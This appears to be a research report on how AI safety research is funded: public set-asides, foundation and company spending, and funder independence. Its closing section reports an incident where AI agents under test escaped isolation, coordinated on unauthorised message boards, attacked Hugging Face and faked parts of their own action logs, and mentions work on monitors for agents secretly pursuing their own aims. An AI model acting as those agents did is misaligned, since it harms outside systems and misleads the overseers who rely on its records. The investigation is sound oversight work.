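Suppose a university has a $1 million grant to make a language model follow instructions more reliably. After Congress reserves 5% of research money for safety, the university relabels the project as alignment research. The agency can then report more safety spending without funding any new experiments.

This was less of a problem in genome research. A laboratory could hardly pass off DNA sequencing as legal scholarship, and people from different professions did the two kinds of work. AI safety and capability researchers often have the same training and run similar experiments, and one project can advance both safety and capabilities.

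The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from other research, because companies know far more about their own work than any inspector. It would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from research done with their reserved computing power. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But if the rules required too much openness, companies might keep their best models out of safety experiments to avoid revealing how they work. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, which outside auditors would check.

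This remedy would do little for public grants, because university researchers usually want to publish, whether their work is about safety or capability. A public funder needs to judge a project's purpose before funding it. The NSF did this in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which excluded projects with only incidental safety benefits. Congress could count only grants from calls with a similar rule toward the reserved share, and require the agency to publish its spending under the same definition for the three years before the share took effect. If the safety total then jumped while the list of grantees stayed the same, relabelling would be the likely explanation.

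Some overlap would remain, and it affects more than how spending is classified. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the safety share before knowing how productive safety research will be. The loss is small in the cases tested, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. In that case the rule can speed up the development it was meant to make safer. The model covers one company's computing power during very rapid progress, so its results are only suggestive for a public research budget.

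### Are there enough good proposals?

A third of all federal AI research money, or $933 million, would probably be more than safety researchers could use well at first. Grants in the UK-led Alignment Project averaged about $600,000. At that size, $933 million would pay for about 1,550 new grants a year, almost twice the number of applications the project received worldwide. The 5% reserve of $140 million would pay for about 230, more than the 101 applications the project shortlisted.

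This comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-third proposal. Bengio and colleagues would also fund work on bias, cyber defence and much else that the Alignment Project did not cover, and some experiments need far more than $600,000. More researchers would apply if they expected the money to last. But not all of them could apply in the first year, and an agency under pressure to spend $933 million would lower its standards or relabel other research as safety work.

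Three features of the genome programme help with this. It began at 3%, so the first grant officers did not have to spend the full share at once. It paid for training, which took 18% of its budget as late as 2020. It also had the escape clause, but an AI version would need a further safeguard, because an agency that didn't want to fund safety could write a narrow call, receive few applications and certify a shortage. Congress could require the agency to put the unspent money into doctoral training and computing access for safety researchers, so that declaring a shortage would not free the money for other work.

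In Gan's model, however, it is better to do more of the safety research near the start, because knowledge acquired early reduces the danger at every later stage. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when the company shifts computing power from customers to safety, most heavily in the early period. Gan presents these figures as results of assumptions about risk, not as estimates. The argument for doing more research early is still plausible, and it is a reason not to wait for a trigger of the kind IFP proposes.

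For the NSF, a reasonable compromise would be to start at 5%, with safety defined narrowly, and rise to 10% over five years if reviewers were still turning down good proposals. Based on the 2026 budget request, the reserved amount would grow from $21 million to $41 million a year. Even $21 million is more than the $10 million a year planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and $41 million is small enough for reviewers to remain selective.

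### Companies outside the rule

Reserving a share of the federal research budget for safety does not bind AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues addressed companies as well as governments, but Congress cannot divide a company's budget in an appropriations act. To do that, it would need a regulation and inspectors with enough access to see how the company used its staff and computers.

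Voluntary percentages are easier to obtain but can shrink without anyone breaking a promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured "to date", it was a fixed amount. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the pledge would equal 2% of the new total.

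A public set-aside does not bind companies. This is a reason to regulate them as well, but only a weak argument against the set-aside. NHGRI's reserve did not bind the companies that sold genetic tests, but researchers it funded helped write recommendations for tests sold directly to consumers. Safety researchers with public grants could likewise develop tests that a later law requires companies to use.

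## How much governments, companies and foundations spend

Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. That is nearly eight times what the US, British and Canadian governments together provide in a year, by a reasonable estimate. AI companies may spend about as much on safety staff alone as the foundations spend on AI safety, but they publish so little that any figure for them is partly guesswork.

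### Public money: about $130 million a year

Britain provides more than half of the public money. The UK AI Security Institute's planned £60 million for 2026/27 is about $80 million, while the US centre can receive up to $10 million and the Canadian institute's five-year budget averages about US$7 million a year. The conversion from pounds uses a rate of $1.34, based on OpenAI's gift to the UK-led Alignment Project, which was £5.6 million according to the AI Security Institute and $7.5 million according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

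The NSF doesn't publish a figure for its spending on AI safety, so the total uses a rough estimate of $33 million based on an older sample of its grants. This is the least reliable of the four figures. Without it, the public total falls to $97 million.

The total leaves out South Korea, whose institute has no known budget, and the Netherlands, where nobody has traced any research money to the 2023 motion. It also leaves out ARIA's £59 million ($79 million) Safeguarded AI programme, because that sum covers several years. Britain's additional £120 million would add about $54 million a year if ministers spread it over three years.

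Much of this money pays for testing and standards rather than research in the narrow sense.

### A billion dollars in commitments

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people to work on the subject). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The money in a commitment can take years to reach researchers. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI models that may be working against their developers. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The largest grant, $160 million, is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. It is for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led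 by Geoffrey Irving, formerly the UK institute's chief scientist.

Government budgets are yearly, so a fair comparison needs a yearly figure for Coefficient Giving too. If it paid each year's commitments in three equal yearly instalments, starting in the year it made them, it would pay a third of $168 million, a third of $351 million and a third of $1 billion in 2026, or about $506 million. This payment schedule is hypothetical, and the true figure could well be lower, since about a third of the year's expected commitments came in August. But even half of $506 million would be nearly twice the public total.

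Coefficient Giving is also much faster than a government. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea with him. The NSF aims to answer applicants within six months. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying partly because AI could transform society within a few years. It also expects new donors to enter the field, and wants organisations to have enough staff by then to use the money well. Its own shortage of grantmakers is now the main limit on its growth, so its spending could probably exceed the $1 billion.

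### Smaller foundations, and a donor who changes his mind

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, to fund. Its 2025 recommendations totaled $34.3 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). When the announcement came out, recipients had received only about $6.7 million, through early grants. Another $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

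The fund recommended $548,000 for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but $428,000 of this was a matching pledge. If no other donor had responded, METR would have received $120,000. Matching can bring in new donors, but it makes the recommended total a poor guide to how much researchers will be able to spend.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a reader's tally of recipients by subject, estimates that $29.4 million went to AI. That total includes a lot besides laboratory research. The largest recipients listed were the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with $2.0 million, and the AI Policy Institute, with $1.6 million.

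Tallinn's giving has also varied widely from year to year. The round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to $42.3 million for 2023, including $9.6 million organised by another grant programme, and $24.0 million for 2024. This 43% fall compares with a 13% cut at the UK institute in 2026/27. The fund estimated between $20 million and $40 million for 2026, a range so wide that it is of limited use for planning staffing.

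Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, comes closer to funding only research. In 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). Its 2026 call for proposals offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to more than $5 million for larger ones, but did not state a total. Its separate fellowships, worth more than $18 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2025), also cover medical research and the use of AI in science, so only part of that sum is for AI safety.

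The 2026 call limits overhead, which universities charge for buildings and administration, to 10%. If the percentage applies to research costs, a $1.1 million grant leaves $1 million for research. At a rate of 55%, which is not unusual for federal grants to large American universities, the same grant would leave about $710,000. A foundation's dollar can therefore fund more research than the NSF's, although the university must still find money for its buildings.

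### The OpenAI Foundation's billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become a bigger funder than any of these. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values its 26% stake in the company at around $130 billion. In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without giving a time frame. Bret Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year.

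The foundation has paid out far less in the past. Its grants totaled $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). These included $1 million for a joint AI safety fund and $950,000 for a safety research project at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer.

Only a small part of the new $1 billion seems to be for safety research. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and model safety, but he gives no separate figures. An even split among the four areas would put about $33 million into model safety.

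Other commitments were larger. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* lists $100 million for fighting Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on "economic futures". OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports another $50 million for 163 community non-profits. With the resilience grants, these commitments total $530 million, of which model safety would get about 6% under the even split. The OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's post as the programme's latest news on 1 October, so a list of the grants may not have appeared by then.

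### Estimating what companies spend

Companies rarely publish a budget for safety research. Those that publish accounts usually report all research and development spending as a single figure. Even inside a company, the boundary between safety research and product work is unclear.

The best available way to estimate company spending is to multiply a plausible number of researchers by a plausible cost per researcher. The estimate below uses assumed rather than counted numbers for the leading American companies. The low case is three companies with 100 safety researchers each, about the number of technical staff at the UK institute. The high case is five companies with 200 each.

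Estimates of the cost per person are slightly better supported. NIST's request for the US centre works out to about $640,000 for each additional full-time employee. Companies compete for the same people with higher pay, much of it in shares. Even the organisation that maintains the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant software advertised a salary of $250,000 to $350,000 for an engineer, before other costs.

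| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of each | $0.6 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Total staff cost | $180 million | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| AI chips per researcher, running all year | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| Computing cost at $3 per chip-hour | $63 million | $841 million | $3.4 billion |
| Staff and computing | $243 million | $1.3 billion | $4.9 billion |

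The highest staff estimate is about eight times the lowest, and adding computing increases the ratio to 20. A company could also raise its figure without doing more research by counting the engineers who build filters for dangerous requests.

Computing may cost more than salaries because many safety experiments have to be large. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 answers, researchers need about a million answers to see ten cases. They may then have to retrain the model several times to find out what caused the behaviour. At $3 an hour each, 38 chips running all year cost as much as a researcher paid $1 million. Companies probably pay less than $3 because they buy computing in bulk. But a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve customers, and no safety budget would include the lost revenue.

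### What became of OpenAI's 20%

The best-known company pledge was for computing power rather than money. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its capacity to a new "superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune reported the same month, citing several unnamed people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

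The anonymous sources came from a team that had just lost an internal dispute, so their account may be one-sided. The pledge was made for that team, which no longer existed ten months later. However, OpenAI moved some of the work to other groups, and the pledge runs until July 2027. OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would show whether it is keeping the pledge.

This is only one pledge from one company, but it is a good reason to leave promises of internal resources out of any funding total until somebody outside the company can check them. A team inside a company cannot enforce its own managers' promise. OpenAI could have made its pledge much easier to check by stating a number of chip-hours for each year and letting an auditor confirm them.

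The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a later promise by OpenAI to provide operators of essential services with AI tools, training and technical support. This help could prevent a lot of damage, but it is not research on how AI systems behave. OpenAI's own products may also make up part of the billion.

### The companies' joint fund

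Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint fund for outside researchers, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, launched in October 2023. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the total at more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Forum's current page, *AI Safety Fund*, gives the same figure. Spread over three years, that is about $3.3 million a year from the companies and their partners.

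Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, of grants totaling more than $5 million. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and a Morgan State University team is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. Several other projects also concern testing.

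The organisation that managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and planned to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems. There is no sign that the companies have contributed more to the fund since then. But OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project was about three-quarters the size of the whole fund.

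### Governments, foundations and companies compared

The table uses 2026 figures where they exist. The third column shows money that a funder has promised, budgeted or approved, and the fourth shows money awarded or spent. The two figures marked as estimates in the fourth column are based on the invented payment schedule and the assumed headcounts above.

| Funder or programme | Period | Promised or approved, $ million | Awarded or spent, $ million | Main use |
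|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Fiscal 2026 | Up to 10 | No figure | Testing and standards |
| NSF, safety share | Fiscal 2026 | 33 (estimate) | No figure | University research, broadly defined |
| UK institute | 2026/27 | 80 | No figure | Testing, research and grants |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Whole programme | 79 | No figure | Research |
| Canadian institute | Yearly average | 7 | 1.7 awarded in 2025 | Research |
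| South Korean institute | 2026 | No figure | No figure | Policy, testing and research |
| Alignment Project (joint) | First round | 36 | 36 awarded | Research |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over 1,000 | About 506 paid (estimate) | Research, security and training |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | 2026 | Over 130 | No figure | Four subjects, one of them model safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | 34 | 6.7 paid at announcement | Research, forecasting and advocacy |
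| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | 2025 | 10 | 10 awarded | Research |
| AI Safety Fund (joint) | Since October 2023 | Over 10 | Over 5 awarded to latest group | Testing and research |
| Companies' own safety staff | 2026 | No figure | 180 to 1,500 (estimate) | Research and product safety |

Adding up a column of the table would count some money twice. The Alignment Project, for example, includes money from several other funders listed. New joint programmes will make this harder to avoid. Technion's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) describes a call for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents. The money comes from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and two other organisations, each of which could reasonably mention the full programme in its own annual report.

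A rough estimate of total yearly spending is $1.2 billion, excluding company computing. Public bodies provide about $130 million of this, or about a tenth. Foundations probably pay just under $600 million, if Coefficient Giving's payments follow the invented schedule and the OpenAI Foundation puts $33 million into model safety. The middle estimate for company staff is $500 million, and the full range of staff estimates puts the total between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion.

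That share is low for a subject in which many of the benefits go to people who will never buy an AI product. But the comparison overstates what foundations spend on research, because their categories include training, forecasting and advocacy. A strict definition of research would reduce all three sums, and there is not enough detail to say which would fall most.

### Ten million dollars and 725 billion

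Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The US centre's yearly budget of $10 million is about 0.0014% of that.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is little help in judging whether the centre has enough money. Capital spending is mostly for buildings, chips and other equipment that companies will use for several years, partly to run ordinary services for their customers, and it is not research spending. A team that tests a model does not need to cost as much as the data centres that run it.

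Research budgets make a fairer comparison. The centre's $10 million is about 0.4% of the $2.8 billion that the US government requested for AI research in fiscal 2026. That share is still small, and Congress can change it without affecting what companies spend.

The capital spending figure is more useful for judging what the industry could afford. Just 0.1% of it would be $725 million, more than five times the public total for safety. Companies that can spend $725 billion on equipment cannot plausibly claim that a lack of money stops them from putting more than $10 million into a joint safety fund. A shortage of good researchers would be a better explanation, though the fund turned down about nine in ten proposals in its latest round.

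### What a research dollar buys when AI does some of the work

AI agents that write code and run experiments could let researchers do more with any of these sums. How much more depends on what limited the research before.

If two researchers cost $450,000 for a year, a $600,000 grant, which is close to the average in the Alignment Project, leaves $150,000 for computing. At $3 per chip-hour, that buys 50,000 chip-hours, enough for 100 experiments of 500 chip-hours each, though the team may have time to set up only 40.

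If agents let the same two researchers set up 400 experiments instead of 40, the computing budget would still cover only 100, so the grant would buy two and a half times as many experiments rather than ten times. With one researcher instead of two, the team could move $225,000 into computing and run 250 experiments. That person would then have to check all 250 sets of results, and running the agents would use some of the money.

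Checking agents' work could become the most expensive part of the research. An agent can easily improve a score on a test with known answers, but it is much harder to establish whether a model's stated reasoning is the real cause of its behaviour. An agent that produces a convincing but wrong analysis may waste more of a researcher's time than it saves. It might also have the faults that the experiment is meant to detect.

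Funders that pay mainly for salaries would gain least from cheaper experiments. Canada's first C$100,000 grants, for example, left little money for computing. Coefficient Giving already encourages organisations to ask for larger computing budgets. AI companies would probably gain most, because they have the chips and early access to the best agents, but they can use the same agents to make their models more capable. Safety research could therefore fall behind work on capabilities even if safety researchers ran many more experiments each year.

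A legislature that sets a research budget for several years cannot know how quickly the split between salaries and computing will change. It can at least let grant holders move money between the two without asking for a new grant. The NSF and CIFAR could also collect figures on how their grantees divide the money, which would show whether the next budget needs more for salaries or for computing.

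## Independence and priorities of the three kinds of funder

Foundations and companies pay for most AI safety research, so it matters how much they influence what researchers study and publish. In medicine, company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, even when the work is technically sound. No comparable measurement is known for AI safety. Public money also brings political pressures.

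### Four kinds of independence

Researchers can be independent in choosing the question, doing the work, getting access to the model, and publishing the result. They may have one kind of independence without the others. Suppose a foundation pays a university team, with no conditions, to study whether a commercial chatbot misleads patients. The team still needs records of real conversations, and the company may share them only if it can approve the paper first.

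| | Public money | Company money | Foundation money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Officials set the theme, and researchers usually propose the projects | Managers decide for their own staff, and the company sets the theme of its grants | The donor or its advisers decide, sometimes after an open call |
| Doing the work | Government staff or universities | Mostly the company's staff | Universities and non-profits |
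| Access to closed models | Needs a company's consent | Full access for some staff | Needs a company's consent |
| Publishing the result | Universities are largely free, but government staff need permission | Managers can hold back a paper | Largely free, unless a company attached conditions to access |

Company staff can examine a model in ways outsiders cannot, but they have the least freedom to publish. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, cite a leak in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's public papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that competition and the laboratory's shift from pure research to products may have contributed.

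### What medicine found out about sponsors

The best evidence on sponsors comes from trials of drugs and medical devices. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues in 2017. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored trials with others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

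Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to have results showing that the product worked. If 60 of every 100 other trials had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the difference in results and low for the difference in conclusions.

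Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets the treatment), so careless work does not explain the gap. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so sponsorship probably has some of its influence when people write up the findings. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors may influence a study, including how they frame the question and which results they report. Even in a flawless trial, a company can favor its drug by testing it against a weak competitor.

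Companies usually pay for a large trial only after a drug has done well in smaller ones, so their trials should succeed more often even without bias. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results. Both explanations are probably partly right.

A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, has similar findings for 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The researchers classed only five of the 409 as having data available to others.

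The medical evidence is weakest on harms, the subject closest to AI safety. Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on whether sponsored trials report fewer harms. Their estimate is compatible with sponsored trials being a third less likely to report favourable safety results, or almost three times as likely.

### Company money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla examined 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found enough information about 149 to judge whether a large technology company had ever given them a grant or award. Seventy-seven of the 149 (52%) had received one. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

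In the same study, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had company money, which is also 58%. Ethics researchers were apparently no more dependent on companies than their colleagues in AI, so their share does not suggest that companies single them out.

The missing information about the other 118 professors matters more, because the overall share with company money would be 29% if none of them had any and 73% if all of them did. The study also counts a single award from years ago the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory, and it does not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

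Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove companies intend to influence anyone, but argue that influence does not require intent, because professors who need grants will choose questions that funders like. Google has used a similar argument, dismissing criticism from a campaign group because Oracle, which has an interest in hurting Google, funded it.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022.

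These figures are much lower than those of Abdalla and Abdalla because a professor who once won a Google award can write a paper with only public money. They are also a minimum, because the database lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and the count probably misses much of what companies publish themselves. Employees rarely thank their own company for their salaries.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. This may be because companies pick strong researchers and give them more computing power. But other scientists are likely to take up the questions in highly cited papers, so companies can influence a field while funding only a tenth of it.

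### How much of this applies to AI safety?

Sponsors could easily influence AI safety research in the same ways they influence medical research. Suppose a company pays a university team to test a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The filter stops 99% of known attacks and 70% of new ones. Without falsifying anything, the team could test only known attacks, or test both kinds and put only the 99% figure in the title.

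The effect size of 1.27 does not carry over to AI safety research. Most reports of clinical trials declare their funding, and trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to combine. AI safety papers ask very different questions and have no common measure of success. Many are also closer to basic science. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, less is known about industry influence there than in clinical trials.

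It is unclear which results a company would prefer. A drug company seldom gains from announcing that its product is dangerous, but an AI company might if the finding makes its model look powerful or encourages rules that competitors would struggle to meet. Anthropic has published accounts of people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns.

Independent research is in one respect harder in AI safety than in medicine, because a university can buy a drug and run its own trial but cannot reconstruct how millions of people use a chatbot. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies that might face regulation control the data needed to study their products and also fund much of the research. Replacing company grants with public ones would solve the funding problem but would not give researchers access to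 the data.

### Political pressure on public money

In early March 2025, NIST sent a new agreement to the members of a research consortium attached to what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The consortium began with more than 280 organisations. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped work on tracing the origin of digital content and labelling AI-generated material. Members were now to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

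Biometric Update describes the change more strongly, as an instruction to remove all references to these subjects from the partners' objectives. The agreement covered joint work with NIST, so members could still study fairness with other funding. But the change directly affected the choice of research questions, and it came from the administration rather than from scientists or Congress.

Smith (2025) notes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* that the wording echoes an executive order President Trump signed in January 2025. The new instruction is hard to apply. If a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, a researcher could call this a fairness problem, which NIST had dropped, or a biased system, which it wanted to fix. Because the same data would support either description, a cautious researcher might avoid the subject.

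In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes the new focus as measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of AI developed in the United States. Safety research remains part of the consortium's work, since one of its six task groups covers testing and another deals partly with AI risks. But promoting a country's AI products can conflict with looking for their faults.

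The British government made a similar choice in 2025, when it said its institute would no longer focus on bias or AI-generated disinformation (Fortune, 2025). A month after the American consortium was renamed, the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models. By then, government researchers had lost some freedom to choose research topics and publish findings.

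Congress has also put pressure on research partners. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about the new safety institute's plans to fund outside groups. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories, including Lofgren and Obernolte, who later wanted to give the centre $100 million a year.

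Members of a House committee wrote a letter saying they were worried that NIST might fund organisations that did not have to be open about their research, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). The letter did not name any, but two unnamed people told a reporter that one was RAND, an American think tank. A copy of that reporter's article, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, adds that the letter's footnotes cite a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as work that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND's spokeswoman said the committee had misrepresented the organisation.

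This was mostly legitimate oversight, because members asked how an agency would choose its grantees and did not tell it what the research should find. NIST said it would reply, and on 19 December it asked outside experts for advice on testing AI models. AIPressRoom reports that it was unclear whether the request was a response to the letter.

The complaint about peer review is harder to act on. Reviews can take months, and a company may replace its model in that time. Many AI safety researchers also publish before any journal has reviewed their work. A strict rule requiring peer review would have excluded useful studies along with poor ones. NIST could instead have required grantees to publish their methods and data so that other researchers could check them.

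Critics also feared that a few wealthy donors could influence government policy by funding the RAND experts whom officials consult. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) describes the think tank as having deep ties to technology billionaires and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

### A few donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 87% of estimated yearly foundation spending on AI safety. That estimate depends on an invented payment schedule, but even if Coefficient Giving paid out only half as much, its share would be about 77%. Most of its money has historically come from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

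A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down therefore has few other places to apply. New NSF reviewers may support an unusual idea that others rejected a year earlier, but a small group of grantmakers with settled views may keep rejecting it. Non-profits also have reason to avoid criticising a funder they cannot replace.

Some donors have had a financial interest in AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. The OpenAI Foundation has a closer tie, because its wealth depends mainly on its stake in OpenAI. These ties make it misleading to treat foundation money as a completely separate check on companies, although they do not show that anyone has steered a grant to protect an investment.

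A good defence of these donors is that Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were supporting AI safety research years before Britain set up the first government institute in 2023. There were hardly any other funders for them to push out. Open Philanthropy also helped to bring in public money through the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

This is a convincing defence of the donors' past decisions, but the field still depends on those donors. The first funders also shaped the field by deciding whom to train and which problems looked respectable. Many later reviewers of public grants will have started their careers with those funders' support. A government that wants a second opinion has to pay for researchers outside that group, including some who think its priorities are wrong.

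### Who could check OpenAI's account?

An investigation in summer 2026 shows how little we can learn about independence from the source of the money. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

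METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free credits for using the company's models. The credits are a weaker conflict of interest than cash because METR could not pay salaries with them. They were worth more than three times the guaranteed part of METR's 2025 grant recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A non-profit would have had trouble paying for an investigation on this scale without OpenAI's help.

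At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 records of what individual agents had done, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They eventually had about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

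The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also made unavailable to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not look for it themselves. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had said elsewhere that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

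The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and its plans to prevent another, according to Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that outside security advisers, including CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication and had not agreed to confirm its claims.

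Even the analysis relied on an OpenAI model. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out. Public or foundation money would have removed this problem only if the investigators could also have used another company's model on OpenAI's confidential data.

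OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. As a safeguard, METR could state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text making that clear, and it stated that OpenAI had not. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

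METR acknowledged that two concerns largely unrelated to payment affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It needs good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It still stood by its conclusions.

Restricted access was still much better than none, because it produced findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the records, agents successfully faked part of the log of their own actions, though only in small and obvious tests.

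But OpenAI's terms left out some of the most useful questions for safety research, three of which METR had recently proposed that investigators of such incidents should answer: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence, like those who examine air accidents, could have pursued all three without worrying about being invited back.

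### What each kind of funder pays for

Broadly, governments fund measurement and national security, companies fund methods they can use in products, and foundations fund work on long-term and catastrophic risks. The evidence for this common generalisation is best for companies, because researchers have counted their papers.

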